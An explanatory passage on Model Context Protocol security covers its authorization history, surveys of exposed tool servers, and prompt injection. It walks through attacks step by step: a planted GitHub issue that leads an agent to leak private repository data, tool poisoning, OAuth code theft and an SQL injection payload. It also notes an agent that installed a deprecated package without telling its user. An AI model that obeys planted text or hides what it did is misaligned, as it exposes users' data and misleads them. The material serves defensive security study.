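The part of premise 3 about cost is much weaker than it was a few years ago for well-maintained libraries, but as strong as ever for abandoned devices. Cheap AI searches for flaws may leave those devices worse off. Aitel and Geer warn that AI tools help attackers work backwards from a patch to the flaw it repairs, which endangers machines that still run the old version. During the PHP emergency, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to consider taking offline any system they could not fix.

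## How the Model Context Protocol was designed and then tightened

Premise 5 is that AI tool ecosystems run on the same layers as older software, that developers are building them in the same way, and that the results will be the same. The Model Context Protocol is a good first test because its developers have published five dated specifications, which show what they left out in November 2024 and how soon they added it.

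### How a tool call works

The host is the AI application that the user sees, such as an assistant on a patient's computer. The Model Context Protocol documentation gives the code editor Visual Studio Code as an example. For each tool server it uses, the host runs a client, a component that handles the connection to that server.

The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification of tools sets out the order of events, which for the clinic would be:

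1. The client asks the clinic's tool server which tools it offers.
2. The server returns a definition of each tool.
3. The host gives these definitions to the language model, together with the patient's request.
4. The model chooses a tool and fills in its inputs.
5. The client sends the call to the server, which runs the tool and returns the result.
6. The host passes the result to the model, which answers the patient or calls another tool.

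A shortened definition might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "move_booking",
  "description": "Move a visit to another free slot",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "booking": { "type": "string" },
      "new_slot": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["booking", "new_slot"]
  }
}
```

The server can use the schema to reject a call with a missing input, but the schema does not determine who may move which booking. The model relies on the description to choose a tool, so whoever writes the description can influence the model. This is one route for prompt injection.

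### Local and remote connections

A tool server can run on the user's computer or remotely. In a local connection, the host starts the server as a program and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output (STDIO), the channels that command-line programs use for text. In a remote connection, messages travel over HTTP, and one server typically serves many clients.

Local and remote MCP connections both depend on older layers. Their messages use JSON-RPC, an existing format for calling functions in another program. A remote connection also needs HTTP, DNS and TCP/IP. The NSA points out that MCP relies on the connection's encryption and cannot check that the encryption is on. A local server depends on the user's operating system, which on an ordinary desktop usually gives the server all the permissions of the user who started it.

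So the modest claim in premise 5, that tool servers run on the same layers as other software, is true. MCP lets developers avoid one old problem, memory errors, by writing tool servers in memory-safe languages. The four main official software development kits are for TypeScript, Python, Go and C#. The runtimes beneath some of these languages still contain a lot of C and C++.

Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads of the kits a month, a fourfold increase during the year, while the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement gives a figure close to half a billion. These figures overstate the number of users, since automated systems often download a kit again each time they build a program. Anthropic's directory lists more than 950 tool servers, which millions of people use every day.

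### November 2024: no authorization

The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2024) said that authentication and authorization were "not currently part of the core MCP specification" and that the developers were considering ways to introduce them. Until then, clients and servers could agree on their own methods. The first version did advise hosts to show users which tools the model could reach and to ask for confirmation before operations.

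Jaiswal (2026), in *MCP 2026-07-28*, a guide for the Agentic AI Foundation, explains that the developers originally had in mind a single AI application talking to a server on the same computer. A login adds little there, because strangers cannot normally reach the server. But the first version also supported connections over HTTP. If the clinic had followed only the specification when it put its tool server online, anyone who found the address could have read the patients' notes.

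### March 2025: logins through OAuth

The second version added a framework based on OAuth 2.1, a draft revision of a standard that websites already used to let one program act for a user of another. The login works roughly like this:

1. The client calls the clinic's tool server, which replies that it needs authorization.
2. The client opens the patient's browser at an authorization server, a program that handles logins and permissions.
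3. The patient logs in and approves the request. The authorization server sends the browser to a return address belonging to the client, with a short-lived code attached.
4. The client exchanges the code for an access token, a string of characters that it includes in every later request.

This keeps strangers out without giving the AI application the patient's password. But anyone who obtains the token can use it, so most of the later changes concern ways to steal a token or the code that can be exchanged for one.

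The March version already required PKCE, a defence against theft of the code. The client invents a secret, sends a scrambled form of it in step 2, and sends the secret itself in step 4. A thief who intercepts only the code cannot complete the exchange.

### June 2025: tokens for one server only

Under the March rules, a tool server could also be its own authorization server. *Improving The Model Context Protocol Authorization Spec* (den.dev) argues that people who write tool servers often lack the knowledge to build login systems and shouldn't need it. The June version therefore separated the two jobs, so that a clinic could use an established login provider.

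It also dealt with look-alike servers. Suppose a criminal runs a tool server whose address differs from the clinic's by one letter, and a patient connects to it by mistake. The false server directs the client to the clinic's real authorization server, so the patient sees the real login page and approves. The client then sends the token to the criminal, who uses it to read the patient's records at the clinic.

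Since June 2025, the client has had to specify which server it wants a token for. It takes this from the address it is connected to, so the false server cannot substitute the clinic's address. As den.dev explains, the authorization server can show the patient the misspelled address before approval. If the patient approves anyway, the token works only at the criminal's server, because the clinic's server has to reject tokens issued for any other server.

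According to the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), this protection still works only if the authorization server supports the feature. The rules also forbid a tool server from passing a client's token to another service. If the clinic's server needs data from a laboratory, it must get a separate token for the laboratory.

### November 2025: a better way to identify clients

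An authorization server must identify which client is requesting access and where to send the code. MCP makes this difficult because a patient's assistant may connect to a clinic that the assistant's developers have never heard of. The March version recommended automatic registration, in which the client sends its name and return address to the authorization server.

*Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents* (Carleton and Parecki, 2025) points out that the authorization server then has to trust what the client claims about itself. A criminal could register under a well-known assistant's name with his own return address. A patient who recognised the name and approved the request would send him the code.

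In the new method, the client's identifier is a web address where its developer publishes a file listing the client's name and permitted return addresses. The authorization server fetches the file and refuses any return address not listed there. The criminal would have to take over the developer's website to add an address. The method relies on HTTPS, a security measure added to the web decades ago, to show that the file came from that website.

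Carleton and Parecki acknowledge a remaining weakness. Desktop applications often receive the code at an address on the user's computer, so a malicious program on that computer can use the genuine application's identifier, listen at the same address and intercept the code. Automatic registration has the same problem.

Automatic registration also makes possible a "confused deputy" attack, in which a program uses its own permissions on behalf of the wrong person. Suppose the clinic's tool server connects to an online calendar and uses the same identifier there for every client. A patient has approved this connection once, and the calendar company has left a cookie in the patient's browser to remember it. The attack then goes as follows:

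1. A criminal registers a new client with the clinic's tool server and sends the patient a link.
2. The patient clicks it, and the calendar company recognises the cookie and skips its approval page.
3. The tool server sends its own code to the criminal's return address.
4. The criminal exchanges the code for a token and reaches the patient's calendar through the clinic's server.

The Model Context Protocol (2025) security guidance therefore requires such a tool server to ask for the user's consent separately for each client.

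The November version also let servers request permissions in stages. The clinic can start with a token that only allows it to list free slots and ask for more permissions when the patient wants to move a visit, so a token stolen before then can't be used to move visits.

### July 2026: checking who issued the code

A mix-up attack exploits a client that uses several authorization servers. Suppose a patient's assistant connects to a criminal's tool server, which has its own authorization server. That authorization server redirects the patient's browser to the clinic's authorization server. The patient approves, and the clinic's server returns a code to the assistant. The assistant handles the code as if it came from the criminal's authorization server and sends it there to get a token. The criminal can then exchange the code for a token at the clinic's server.

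To prevent these attacks, each authorization server includes its identifier in its reply. Before sending the code anywhere, the client compares this identifier with the one it recorded at the start and rejects the reply if they differ. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release candidate announcement, these attacks are more common where one client deals with many servers, as in MCP.

This version recommends, but does not require, that authorization servers identify themselves. If the clinic's authorization server sends no identifier and the criminal's does not claim to send one, the client proceeds and the attack can still work. Bob faced the same problem with unsigned email from Alice. The developers expect to require the identifier in a future version.

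Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists a related rule that a client must not reuse one authorization server's credentials at another. It also records the removal of sessions, in which a server gave the client a number to include in later requests. This change was mainly meant to let any copy of a server handle any request, but it also removes a number that an attacker could steal. Servers that still need to remember earlier steps now issue their own reference numbers and have to check whom each number belongs to. Otherwise, a patient who guesses another patient's number may see that patient's booking.

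Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, notes that OAuth specialists had known the ideas behind these authorization measures for many years. MCP's developers could therefore add the protection quickly.

### Is authorization mandatory?

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization "OPTIONAL for MCP implementations", as it has been since March 2025. Its strict rules apply only to implementations that support authorization. The NSA also calls authorization optional, but Jaiswal's guide describes OAuth 2.1 as a requirement of the July release. In technical standards, "must" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation that developers may depart from for a good reason.

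| Who | What the July 2026 specification asks |
|---|---|
| Remote tool server | May have no authorization. If it has any, it should use the OAuth framework, and must then check every token and reject those issued for other servers |
| Client using the framework | Must specify the intended server, use PKCE, and check the issuer's identifier if there is one |
| Authorization server | Must follow OAuth 2.1, use HTTPS and accept only registered return addresses; should identify itself in replies |
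| Local tool server | Should not use the framework, and should take any passwords or keys from its environment, the settings it receives when it starts |

Requiring authorization on every server would be excessive, since a public weather service may have no reason to require a login. But the specification does not distinguish such a service from one that returns medical records, so a clinic can follow it and still leave its records accessible without a login.

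### Retiring old features

Downgrade attacks depend on old methods staying in use, but until 2026 MCP's developers had no consistent way to retire a feature. In March 2025 they added a method for sending several calls together, then removed it in June without a warning period. They also replaced the HTTP connection that March but set no date for removing the original one.

The Model Context Protocol's deprecation policy now requires at least twelve months between marking a feature as deprecated and removing it. The developers can shorten this to ninety days if the feature presents an active security risk that nobody can fix in place. The main official software development kits must mark deprecated features in their code and should warn when a program uses one. Large companies had called indefinite support for old versions "corrosive tech debt" and asked for clearer limits.

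Automatic client registration is among the features deprecated in July 2026, so it can remain in the specification until at least July 2027. Even then, removal is not automatic, and a kit that supports older versions may keep the feature. The policy gives MCP a regular schedule for removing unsafe parts, which BGP and SMTP never had, but it cannot make anyone update a running server.

In July 2026, the developers were still able to break compatibility with earlier versions, and they did so by removing sessions and the opening exchange between client and server. They said they did not want such breaks to become normal.

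### The dispute over local connections

In 2026 the security company OX Security and Anthropic disagreed about how local servers start. A host gives an official kit a command such as this:

```python
StdioServerParameters(
    command="python",
    args=["myapp.py"]
)
```

The kit runs whatever command it receives. If the command does not start a tool server, the kit reports an error, but the command has already run. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* calls this a systemic vulnerability and links it to more than 30 disclosures. Anthropic called the behaviour expected and held developers responsible for what they pass to the kit.

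OX Security's best evidence is that several companies made similar mistakes:

- Letta AI, a platform for building agents, offered only remote connections on its settings page, but its server also accepted local ones. The researchers altered a request and ran their own commands on Letta AI's servers.
- LangFlow, a tool for building AI applications, let anyone obtain a session token without logging in. An attacker could use it to add a "local" server whose start command took over the machine.
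- Flowise, a similar tool, allowed only certain commands and removed special characters. One permitted program, `npx`, has an option that runs any other command, so the researchers got past the filter in one step.

When separate teams make the same mistake with a tool, the tool's designers probably share some of the blame. Other toolkits, including LangChain and FastMCP, pass commands to the official kit unchanged, so one fix in the official kit could protect many applications. Karger and Schell make a similar point when they compare C with PL/I.

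Anthropic's strongest argument is that the whole purpose of a local connection is to start a program. Most programming languages have functions that run any command, and when an application passes a stranger's text to one of them, people normally blame the application. The kit cannot distinguish a developer's command from an attacker's. A developer who uses a fixed command is not exposed to this problem.

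OX Security proposed two remedies. One is for developers to prepare a list of commands for users to choose from. This would have stopped the attacks on Letta AI and LangFlow if the list contained complete commands, since the Flowise case shows that listing only program names is not enough. But an application such as Visual Studio Code has to let users add servers that its developers have never heard of, so it cannot rely on a fixed list.

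The other remedy would require developers to switch on a setting, `allow_unsafe_command_execution`. In OX Security's example, even the harmless command above needs it. If every local server required the setting, developers would soon copy it without thinking, though it would still help reviewers find the risky lines.

On balance, the flaws were in the applications, but the kit could have made them less likely. A closed list would be a sensible default for websites that accept settings from strangers, with a way for desktop applications to opt out.

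The November 2025 version already had a rule to protect desktop users. A host that offers one-click installation of local servers must show the user the complete command and get consent before running it. This helps a user who is about to install something malicious, but not a company such as Letta AI, where the attacker submits the command. The rule also fails if the host does not follow it. In the code editor Windsurf, a malicious web page could get the AI agent to add a local server to the settings file, and the server's command then ran without further approval.

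### The NSA's guidance

The NSA published its guidance in May 2026, when the November 2025 version of MCP was current. It compared MCP with early web protocols in the freedom its design gives developers, and found that many developers omitted authentication. Others checked who was calling but did not separate permission to read data from permission to change or delete it. After a user approved a server, it could often gain new abilities without further approval.

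The agency also objected that MCP lets servers send requests to clients, which reverses the familiar pattern. Under the July version, a server may send requests to a client only while handling one of that client's own requests. The developers have also deprecated the feature that let servers use the client's language model.

The NSA was too broad in one of its criticisms, that the core specification did not require any management of tokens after they were issued. The November 2025 version already required authorization servers to replace refresh tokens, which clients use to obtain new access tokens, for clients that cannot store a secret securely. But it only recommended short lifetimes for access tokens, so a stolen one might still work for a long time.

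For the clinic, the main recommendations would mean:

- choosing tool servers that someone still maintains, and recording which versions are in use;
- keeping tools that read patients' notes apart from those that handle public information, and running them on the clinic's own machines where possible;
- confining each tool with operating system features such as SELinux, so that it can reach only the files and networks it needs;
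- checking every input, and treating every tool's output as untrusted before another tool uses it;
- signing sensitive messages and giving them an expiry time, so that nobody can alter them or send them again later;
- logging every call, and searching the clinic's network for tool servers that nobody approved.

Most of these methods already help software cope with layers it cannot fully trust. The NSA writes that MCP's problems require changes from the protocol's design onwards, rather than patches at the edges as if they were isolated faults. Yet an organisation can follow nearly all of the NSA's recommendations without changing the protocol. That helps a bank with a security department, but the clinic's only developer is unlikely to manage the whole list.

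### Which kind of "designed without security"

MCP's developers did think about security, since the first specification stated that authorization was missing. OAuth was public and widely used, so protection was not too expensive or secret to include, as it was for some earlier systems. The developers may have left authorization out to release the protocol sooner, but the specifications do not give a reason.

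The Model Context Protocol most closely matches the design that leaves security to whoever installs it. It also partly resembles the history of the wrong attacker, because a server on the user's own computer is like the clinic's machine in its locked room, and developers then moved such servers onto the internet. That match is weaker because the protocol's first version already supported HTTP.

That made the protocol itself fairly easy to repair. The developers added a login framework within five months, whereas DNSSEC and DMARC came many years after the protocols they protect. Thousands of separate operators are left with the harder part, securing each server. The NSA describes a simple weather server that someone deploys without restrictions and later reuses for sensitive data about people at a given location. The July 2026 specification still does not require its operator to add a login.

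## What studies of deployed tool servers have found

A stricter specification protects a clinic only if the people who run its tool server follow it. Since 2025, researchers have scanned the internet for tool servers, read their source code and collected reports of their flaws. Their results help test the ambitious claim in premise 5 that developers of AI tools are repeating old mistakes. Most of the flaws they found are of kinds much older than MCP. It is harder to say how common these flaws are, because in each study the researchers could examine only the servers they could reach.

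### How many servers need no login

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of live servers. The researchers collected 28,715 candidate addresses from FOFA and Shodan, search engines that index machines on the internet. They sent MCP's opening message to each address, and 7,973 replied as a tool server should. In a random sample of 100 of these, only one was not a tool server.

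| What the server requires | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| A key or fixed token | 2,312 | 29.00% |
| A login through OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |

A server that offers only public information may not need a login. The researchers examined a random sample of the open servers, and most were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. But one, which a company had meant for internal use, let anyone who connected query more than 5,000 records, including customers' names, phone numbers and addresses. The paper does not give the sample size, so readers cannot tell how many of the 3,233 open servers are dangerous.

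Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, reports a figure that looks much worse, with 380 of the 414 servers he tested (91.8%) lacking OAuth. Four times in July 2026, he searched eleven sources, including tool directories, package registries and public logs of web certificates. He confirmed 640 servers and tested 414 of them with automated attacks.

The two results do not conflict, because many of the roughly 70% of servers without OAuth in the first study still required a key or fixed token. In one of his four searches, Padilla also found that 106 of 464 servers (23%) let anyone use their tools without a credential, compared with 41% in the first study. Some of the rest were hardly better protected, because their tokens were predictable or even empty.

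The samples differ too. Padilla excluded from his tests any server that answered the opening message with an authentication error, as a well-protected server is likely to do. If this exclusion removed four-fifths of the OAuth servers from the mixture in the table and none of the others, the share without OAuth would rise from 70% to 92%. Nobody knows how many servers Padilla lost this way, but he goes too far in his discussion when he calls the 91.8% "unauthenticated".

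Neither study covers local servers or those inside company networks. Both count a student's experiment the same as a server with a million users. Many of the servers probably were experiments, since 193 of the 464 that Padilla found on 21 July were gone three days later. Only 9 of the 41 he rated most dangerous were gone by then. Across all 640 servers, he counted 687 tools that appeared to run operating system commands for anyone who connected. He identified them mainly from their names and descriptions, so the true number may be lower.

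### Flaws in the logins

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether servers that did use OAuth used it correctly. They started with the 1,118 servers that advertised automatic client registration. They removed duplicates, servers that failed to respond properly, and 316 with strict company access controls, leaving 119. They connected to these from a code editor, using their own accounts, and altered the login requests to see what each server would accept.

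All 119 had at least one flaw. The most common were:

- 114 let anyone register a client with any return address, including a criminal's.
- 81 did not insist on PKCE, the secret that makes a stolen code useless, or accepted a weak form of it.
- 72 did not show users where the code would go before they approved the request.
- 28 accepted a return address that differed from the registered one.

Attackers can combine these flaws. One server, which let AI tools edit a company's documents, had both the second and the fourth. An attacker could take a genuine login link, replace the return address with his own and delete the part that requests PKCE. If an employee clicked the link and approved the request, the attacker would get a code he could exchange for access to the documents.

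The finding that all 119 servers had flaws is less alarming than it sounds, because the researchers chose servers with automatic registration. The most common flaw is closely tied to the purpose of automatic registration, which requires a server to accept return addresses from unknown clients. MCP's developers have since deprecated that method. The sample also excludes the 316 servers with strict access controls, which may well have been safer. Even so, at least 102 of the 119 had another flaw, either in PKCE or on the approval page.

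Ordinary websites make similar mistakes. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study, OAuch, in which 97 of 100 OAuth providers left at least one known threat unaddressed. Attackers could get around PKCE at 43% of the providers that supported it, compared with 68% of the MCP servers. So MCP servers may be somewhat worse than other services, but flaws in some of them were to be expected.

### Old kinds of flaw

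Many of the other flaws arise when a server passes text from a stranger to a more powerful program. SQL injection is a well-known example. SQL is the language in which programs query databases, and the clinic's tool server might look up visits like this:

```sql
SELECT * FROM visits WHERE patient = 'Ann'
```

If the server simply pastes the name into the query, an attacker can give the name as `' OR 1=1 --`. The query becomes:

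```sql
SELECT * FROM visits WHERE patient = '' OR 1=1 --'
```

Since 1 always equals 1, the database returns every patient's visits. The two dashes make the database ignore the leftover quotation mark. Padilla used exactly this text against a server for searching documents, and the server returned far more data than it would for a normal search. The remedy, which is to send the name separately from the query, is also well known.

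Command injection does the same with operating system commands, and path traversal does it with file names. A server that should open only files in one folder may accept `../`, which means "the folder above", and let an attacker reach files outside that folder. Anthropic's server for the version-control program Git had both flaws until December 2025. It passed text from callers into Git commands without checking it and did not properly restrict callers to the project they had permission to use.

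Two collections of reported vulnerabilities show how common each kind is. He, Patel and Wang (2026), in *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*, searched CVE, the public register of disclosed vulnerabilities, for entries up to February 2026. They found 119 records that mentioned MCP and kept 24, after removing unsuitable ones such as those where the abbreviation meant something else, like a type of chip packaging. Wang works at Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, and the other two work at Visa. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) combined CVE records with reports on the GitHub pages of 100 popular servers and collected 53 vulnerabilities in 45 servers.

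| Kind of flaw | CVE only (24) | CVE and GitHub (53) |
|---|---|---|
| Command injection | 7 (29%) | 27 (51%) |
| Path traversal | 5 (21%) | 9 (17%) |
| Unauthorized access | 2 (8%) | 6 (11%) |
| SQL injection | None | 2 (4%) |
| Other | 10 (42%) | 9 (17%) |

The two collections overlap, so they are not independent evidence. They also contain only flaws that somebody found and reported. Among the ten "other" flaws in the smaller collection, four let attackers run their own code by different routes, and one was a password the developers had written into the program.

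Two more were cases of DNS rebinding, an attack that shows how a tool server can inherit a weakness from the layers below. It lets a malicious web page send requests to a local server that has no login because strangers were not expected to reach it. When a user visits the page while a local tool server is accepting HTTP connections, the attacker, who controls the page's domain name, changes its DNS entry to point to the user's own computer. The browser still treats the domain as the same website, so it lets the page send requests to the tool server. The official MCP kit for TypeScript did not protect against this by default until version 1.24.0. Other projects then got the protection by updating the kit.

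He and colleagues conclude that these old flaws reflect missing security requirements in the MCP specification, not isolated mistakes by developers. Their data only partly support this. They trace 18 of the 24 flaws to programs that did not check their input, and only three to gaps in the protocol. A specification can require input checks, but developers still have to implement them.

Akamai, which sells security products, also puts some of the blame on the freedom that MCP gives developers. Its researchers reviewed about 300 official tool servers with the help of an AI tool and described flaws in three:

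- The server for the database Apache Doris checked users' logins, clearance levels and queries. But it did not check the database name, which it put at the front of each query, so an attacker could place a whole SQL command there. Apache fixed this about a month after Akamai reported it.
- The server for the database Apache Pinot accepted connections over the network without a login and ran any query that began with "SELECT". Its developer, StarTree, later added OAuth as an option.
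- A server for Alibaba's database service revealed the structure of stored tables to anyone who connected. Alibaba declined to fix it.

Akamai does not say how many of the 300 servers had flaws, so these cases cannot give a failure rate. The Doris case is still instructive because its developers had clearly thought about security and built several checks, but missed one input.

### Flaws that need a language model

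Some flaws in tool servers have no close equivalent in older software. The main one is prompt injection, in which an AI model reads a piece of text and follows it as if it were an instruction from its user. In tool poisoning, the attacker hides such an instruction in a tool's name or description.

The share of these newer flaws depends heavily on how researchers count. He et al. deliberately excluded prompt injection, and 23 of their 24 vulnerabilities are of long-known kinds, with one unclassified. Padilla looked for both old and new kinds. Padilla's 414 servers had 655 problems, counting each type once per server. Tool poisoning and prompt injection made up 69 of these, or 11%. Without the 380 cases of weak authentication, the share is 25%. But these numbers come from automated tests, one of which searched tool descriptions for suspicious phrases such as "ignore previous instructions".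 Padilla, who worked alone, confirmed only 68 vulnerabilities by hand.

In an earlier study, Hasan and colleagues scanned the source code of 1,899 open-source servers. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) reports that the study found general vulnerabilities, which are of older kinds, in 7.2% of the servers. Zhou and colleagues report that it found tool poisoning, a newer kind, in 5.5%.

The newer kind would be even more common under a broader definition. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) counts a tool as open to prompt injection if text written by an outsider can reach the model through it, even if nobody has fooled a particular model that way. It identifies 95 such tools. One route is the biography on a GitHub profile, where a stranger can write instructions. By this standard, the clinic's tool for reading appointments would be vulnerable if patients could add comments to their bookings,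 even though its code might contain no mistakes.

Long-known kinds of vulnerability therefore dominate the lists of reported vulnerabilities, but this does not show that they are the greater danger. These lists suit faults that a developer can fix in a particular program. A tool that returns a stranger's text may be working as intended, so the danger it poses may not be listed.

Prompt injection can also let an outsider exploit an ordinary command injection flaw that only the computer's owner could otherwise have triggered. An attacker who cannot reach the clinic's server may still be able to plant instructions in an email or web page that the model reads, and the model then sends the harmful input to the server. He and colleagues point out that an attacker could have exploited Anthropic's Git server this way.

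### Legacy software within two years

Many devices run old software that nobody will patch. The MCP ecosystem already has such software, although the protocol was only two years old in November 2026. When Anthropic launched MCP, it published example servers for common tasks. The maintainers archived some of them in May 2025 and no longer fix them.

People still install abandoned tool servers, often without knowing it. Zorz (2026), in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*, describes research by Glow Labs, part of a security company, on transcripts of real sessions with AI coding agents. In one example, a developer asked for a GitHub tool server, and the agent chose Anthropic's abandoned one over the one GitHub maintains. Glow Labs saw the same pattern with several companies' agents and with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

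Glow Labs looked only at sessions in which an agent had installed or suggested an abandoned server. In 98% of them, the agent appears to have recalled the server's name from its training data. In the other 2%, the user had asked for that server. These figures don't measure how often agents choose abandoned servers.

The package registry npm has recorded more than 17.3 million downloads of the deprecated servers since July 2025, and five of those servers are among its 100 most popular MCP packages. Automated systems probably account for many of the downloads.

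Glow Labs found four serious flaws in the old servers. The worst is in a server that lets an agent control a web browser. An attacker can use prompt injection to make the agent start a different program instead of the browser, and so run any command on the developer's computer. The developer has already given permission for web browsing, so the agent's software does not ask again. Glow Labs had seen no attacks that used the flaw, but the maintainers said the archived project would not release a fix.

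This differs from the lock-in that keeps old internet protocols in use. A developer who wants a GitHub server loses nothing by taking the maintained one, and other people's choices hardly matter. The old one survives because a model learned its name while it was current. Nadav Claude Cohen, a researcher at Glow, considers several remedies:

- The companies that make coding agents could have them refuse deprecated servers, but this protects only the users of agents that do so.
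- The companies that train models could update what the models know, which is expensive.
- The owners of the old servers could fix the flaws. Cohen says that only this would protect people who go on using them.

The maintainers said they would consider marking the browser package as deprecated on npm. That may not help much, because in one session an agent read that a package was deprecated, installed it anyway and did not tell the user. Company inventories can miss these servers because the usual command downloads and runs a server without adding it to the project's list of dependencies.

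### Who checks the directories

Developers who choose their own tool servers often look in online directories. OX Security, which sells software security products, tested whether these directories check submissions by sending 11 of them a tool server that could run commands on a user's machine. Nine accepted it. The submission was a harmless demonstration, according to bdtechtalks in *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*. OX Security's *The MCP Supply Chain Risk* reports that the nine did not review the submission and that only GitHub's managed registry blocked it. OX Security does not explain what happened at the remaining directory.

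The test involved one submission to each directory, so it does not show how many harmful servers the directories already contain or how quickly their operators would remove one after a complaint. But Li and Gao (2025) support its main point in *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*. They found that directories had no proper process for vetting submissions and that attackers could exploit this to hijack servers. They examined 67,057 entries in six directories and identified 833 vulnerable servers, about 1.2%. That share is much lower than in the other studies, probably because they concentrated on names and descriptions and did not attack live servers.

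Even when a directory has checks, they can fail. The official MCP Registry verifies that people who publish a server own the software package it refers to. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-45781*, the registry had to fetch a label from another company's system to check one type of package. If that system replied that it was receiving too many requests, the registry skipped the check and accepted the submission, so a publisher could claim someone else's package. This is the opposite of the "fail-secure" behaviour that Lampson and colleagues called for in 1992. The flaw was minor, and the registry's developers have fixed it.

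Even a careful review covers the server only as it was at the time. The operator of a remote server can change what its tools do at any time, and users may keep trusting it because its name and address are the same. Padilla's tests checked for such changes, but they compared each server's tools only about 30 seconds apart, so they would miss a change made a month later.

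## Whether the language model is itself an insecure layer

Even if a tool server has no bugs and checks every login, an agent that uses it can still give a patient's notes to a stranger. The agent uses a language model to make decisions, and the model receives the user's instructions and all other input as one stream of text. If the agent's security depends on the model, premise 2 applies to the model as much as to the operating system.

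### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model repeatedly predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from all the earlier ones. Suppose a doctor asks the clinic's agent to summarise the comments that patients have attached to tomorrow's bookings. The host joins the clinic's standing instructions, the tool definitions, the doctor's request and the comments into one text for the model. If a patient's comment contains an instruction to move that patient to the front of the queue, the model may follow it.

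Prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022, is called indirect when the attacker has no access to the AI system and plants instructions somewhere the system will read them. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it for interview.

Tool descriptions enter the same stream, which makes tool poisoning possible. For example, the clinic might add a free tool server that texts reminders to patients, and the tool's description might contain an instruction to include the doctor's notes in every reminder. The server's operator would receive the notes. The description can also affect how the model uses the clinic's other tools, even if nobody sends a reminder.

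### The GitHub case

In Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), two researchers demonstrated an attack on people who connect an agent to GitHub through its official tool server. The attack needs no malicious tool:

1. A user has a public repository (a project's collection of files) and several private ones. Anyone on GitHub can post an issue, such as a bug report, on the public one.
2. The attacker posts an issue. Simon Willison's Weblog's *GitHub MCP Exploited* quotes its text, which regrets that the project's author is not better known and asks the reader to go through all the author's repositories and write about the author.
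3. The user asks the agent to look at the open issues.
4. The agent reads the issue and does what it asks. It collects information from the private repositories and puts it in a pull request, a proposed change, on the public one, where the attacker can read it.

The researchers used Claude 4 Opus, which was new at the time, and accounts they had set up themselves. The pull request revealed the names of private projects, the user's plan to move to South America, and the user's salary.

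The tool server worked as designed. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that it acts through the user's account, which has permission to read the private repositories. MCP's login rules would not have helped, because no one stole a token. Invariant Labs concludes that GitHub cannot fix the problem by patching the server. The host asked the user to confirm each tool call, but many users choose "Always Allow" and stop reviewing the calls.

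Willison calls the combination that made the leak possible the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to an attacker's instructions, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of them prevents the leak. Invariant Labs suggests limiting an agent to one repository per session, and sells software that enforces such rules. This limit stops the attack whatever the issue contains, but it also prevents a user from having the agent copy a correction from a private project to a public one.

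### Why the remedy for SQL injection does not carry over

SQL injection, which researchers still find in some tool servers, also works by getting data treated as a command. Its standard remedy is the parameterised query:

```sql
SELECT * FROM visits WHERE patient = ?
```

The program sends the query with a placeholder and supplies the name separately. The database works out the structure of the query without the name, so it can only compare the name with the entries in the patient column. If an attacker gives the name as `' OR 1=1 --`, the database looks for a patient with that name and finds none. This protection works for every input, and nobody has to recognise an attack.

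A developer can try something similar with a model by putting markers around the patients' comments, making sure that no comment contains a fake marker, and instructing the model to treat everything between the markers as data. But the model processes the markers and the comments in the same way, as tokens that influence the next token. Training may have made it unlikely to follow instructions between the markers, but nothing prevents it from doing so, and some wording may still cause it to.

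Current models have no internal boundary between instructions and data. For this reason, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in December 2025 that there is a good chance nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries eliminated SQL injection. He calls a model an "inherently confusable deputy". Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, such as the clinic's tool server with its online calendar, but with a model they can only reduce the likelihood of an attack and the harm it does. If the remaining risk is too great, he advises against using a model for that job.

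David C recommends limits enforced by ordinary code, and warns against filters that look for known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly. He also likes a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. Under this rule, once the agent in the GitHub case had read the stranger's issue, it would have had only a stranger's privileges and could not have opened private repositories.

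The two problems also differ in that the clinic never wants a patient's name to work as a database command, but its doctors may well want the agent to act on what it reads. A doctor might tell it to order the tests a specialist recommends in a letter. The letter is both data and a source of instructions, and the agent has to judge which instructions the doctor would accept.

David C's argument about guarantees is convincing, but it does not establish how often attacks will succeed. A model can learn to tell a doctor's request from a patient's comment the same way it learns other distinctions, without a built-in boundary, and it might become very good at it.

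### Training models to rank their sources

AI companies do train models to make this distinction, usually by ranking the sources of text. The developer's rules come first and the user's requests second, while text that arrives through a tool has no authority of its own. During training, the model is given examples in which these sources conflict and is rewarded for following the higher-ranked one.

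Training a model to resist attacks requires a supply of good attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack its other models so it could find and fix weaknesses before release. OpenAI's latest models already did so well on the common tests that the tests were no longer informative. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which the user tries to override higher-ranked instructions, worked on GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026. Indirect attacks, through sources such as emails and web pages, worked 3.77% of the time.

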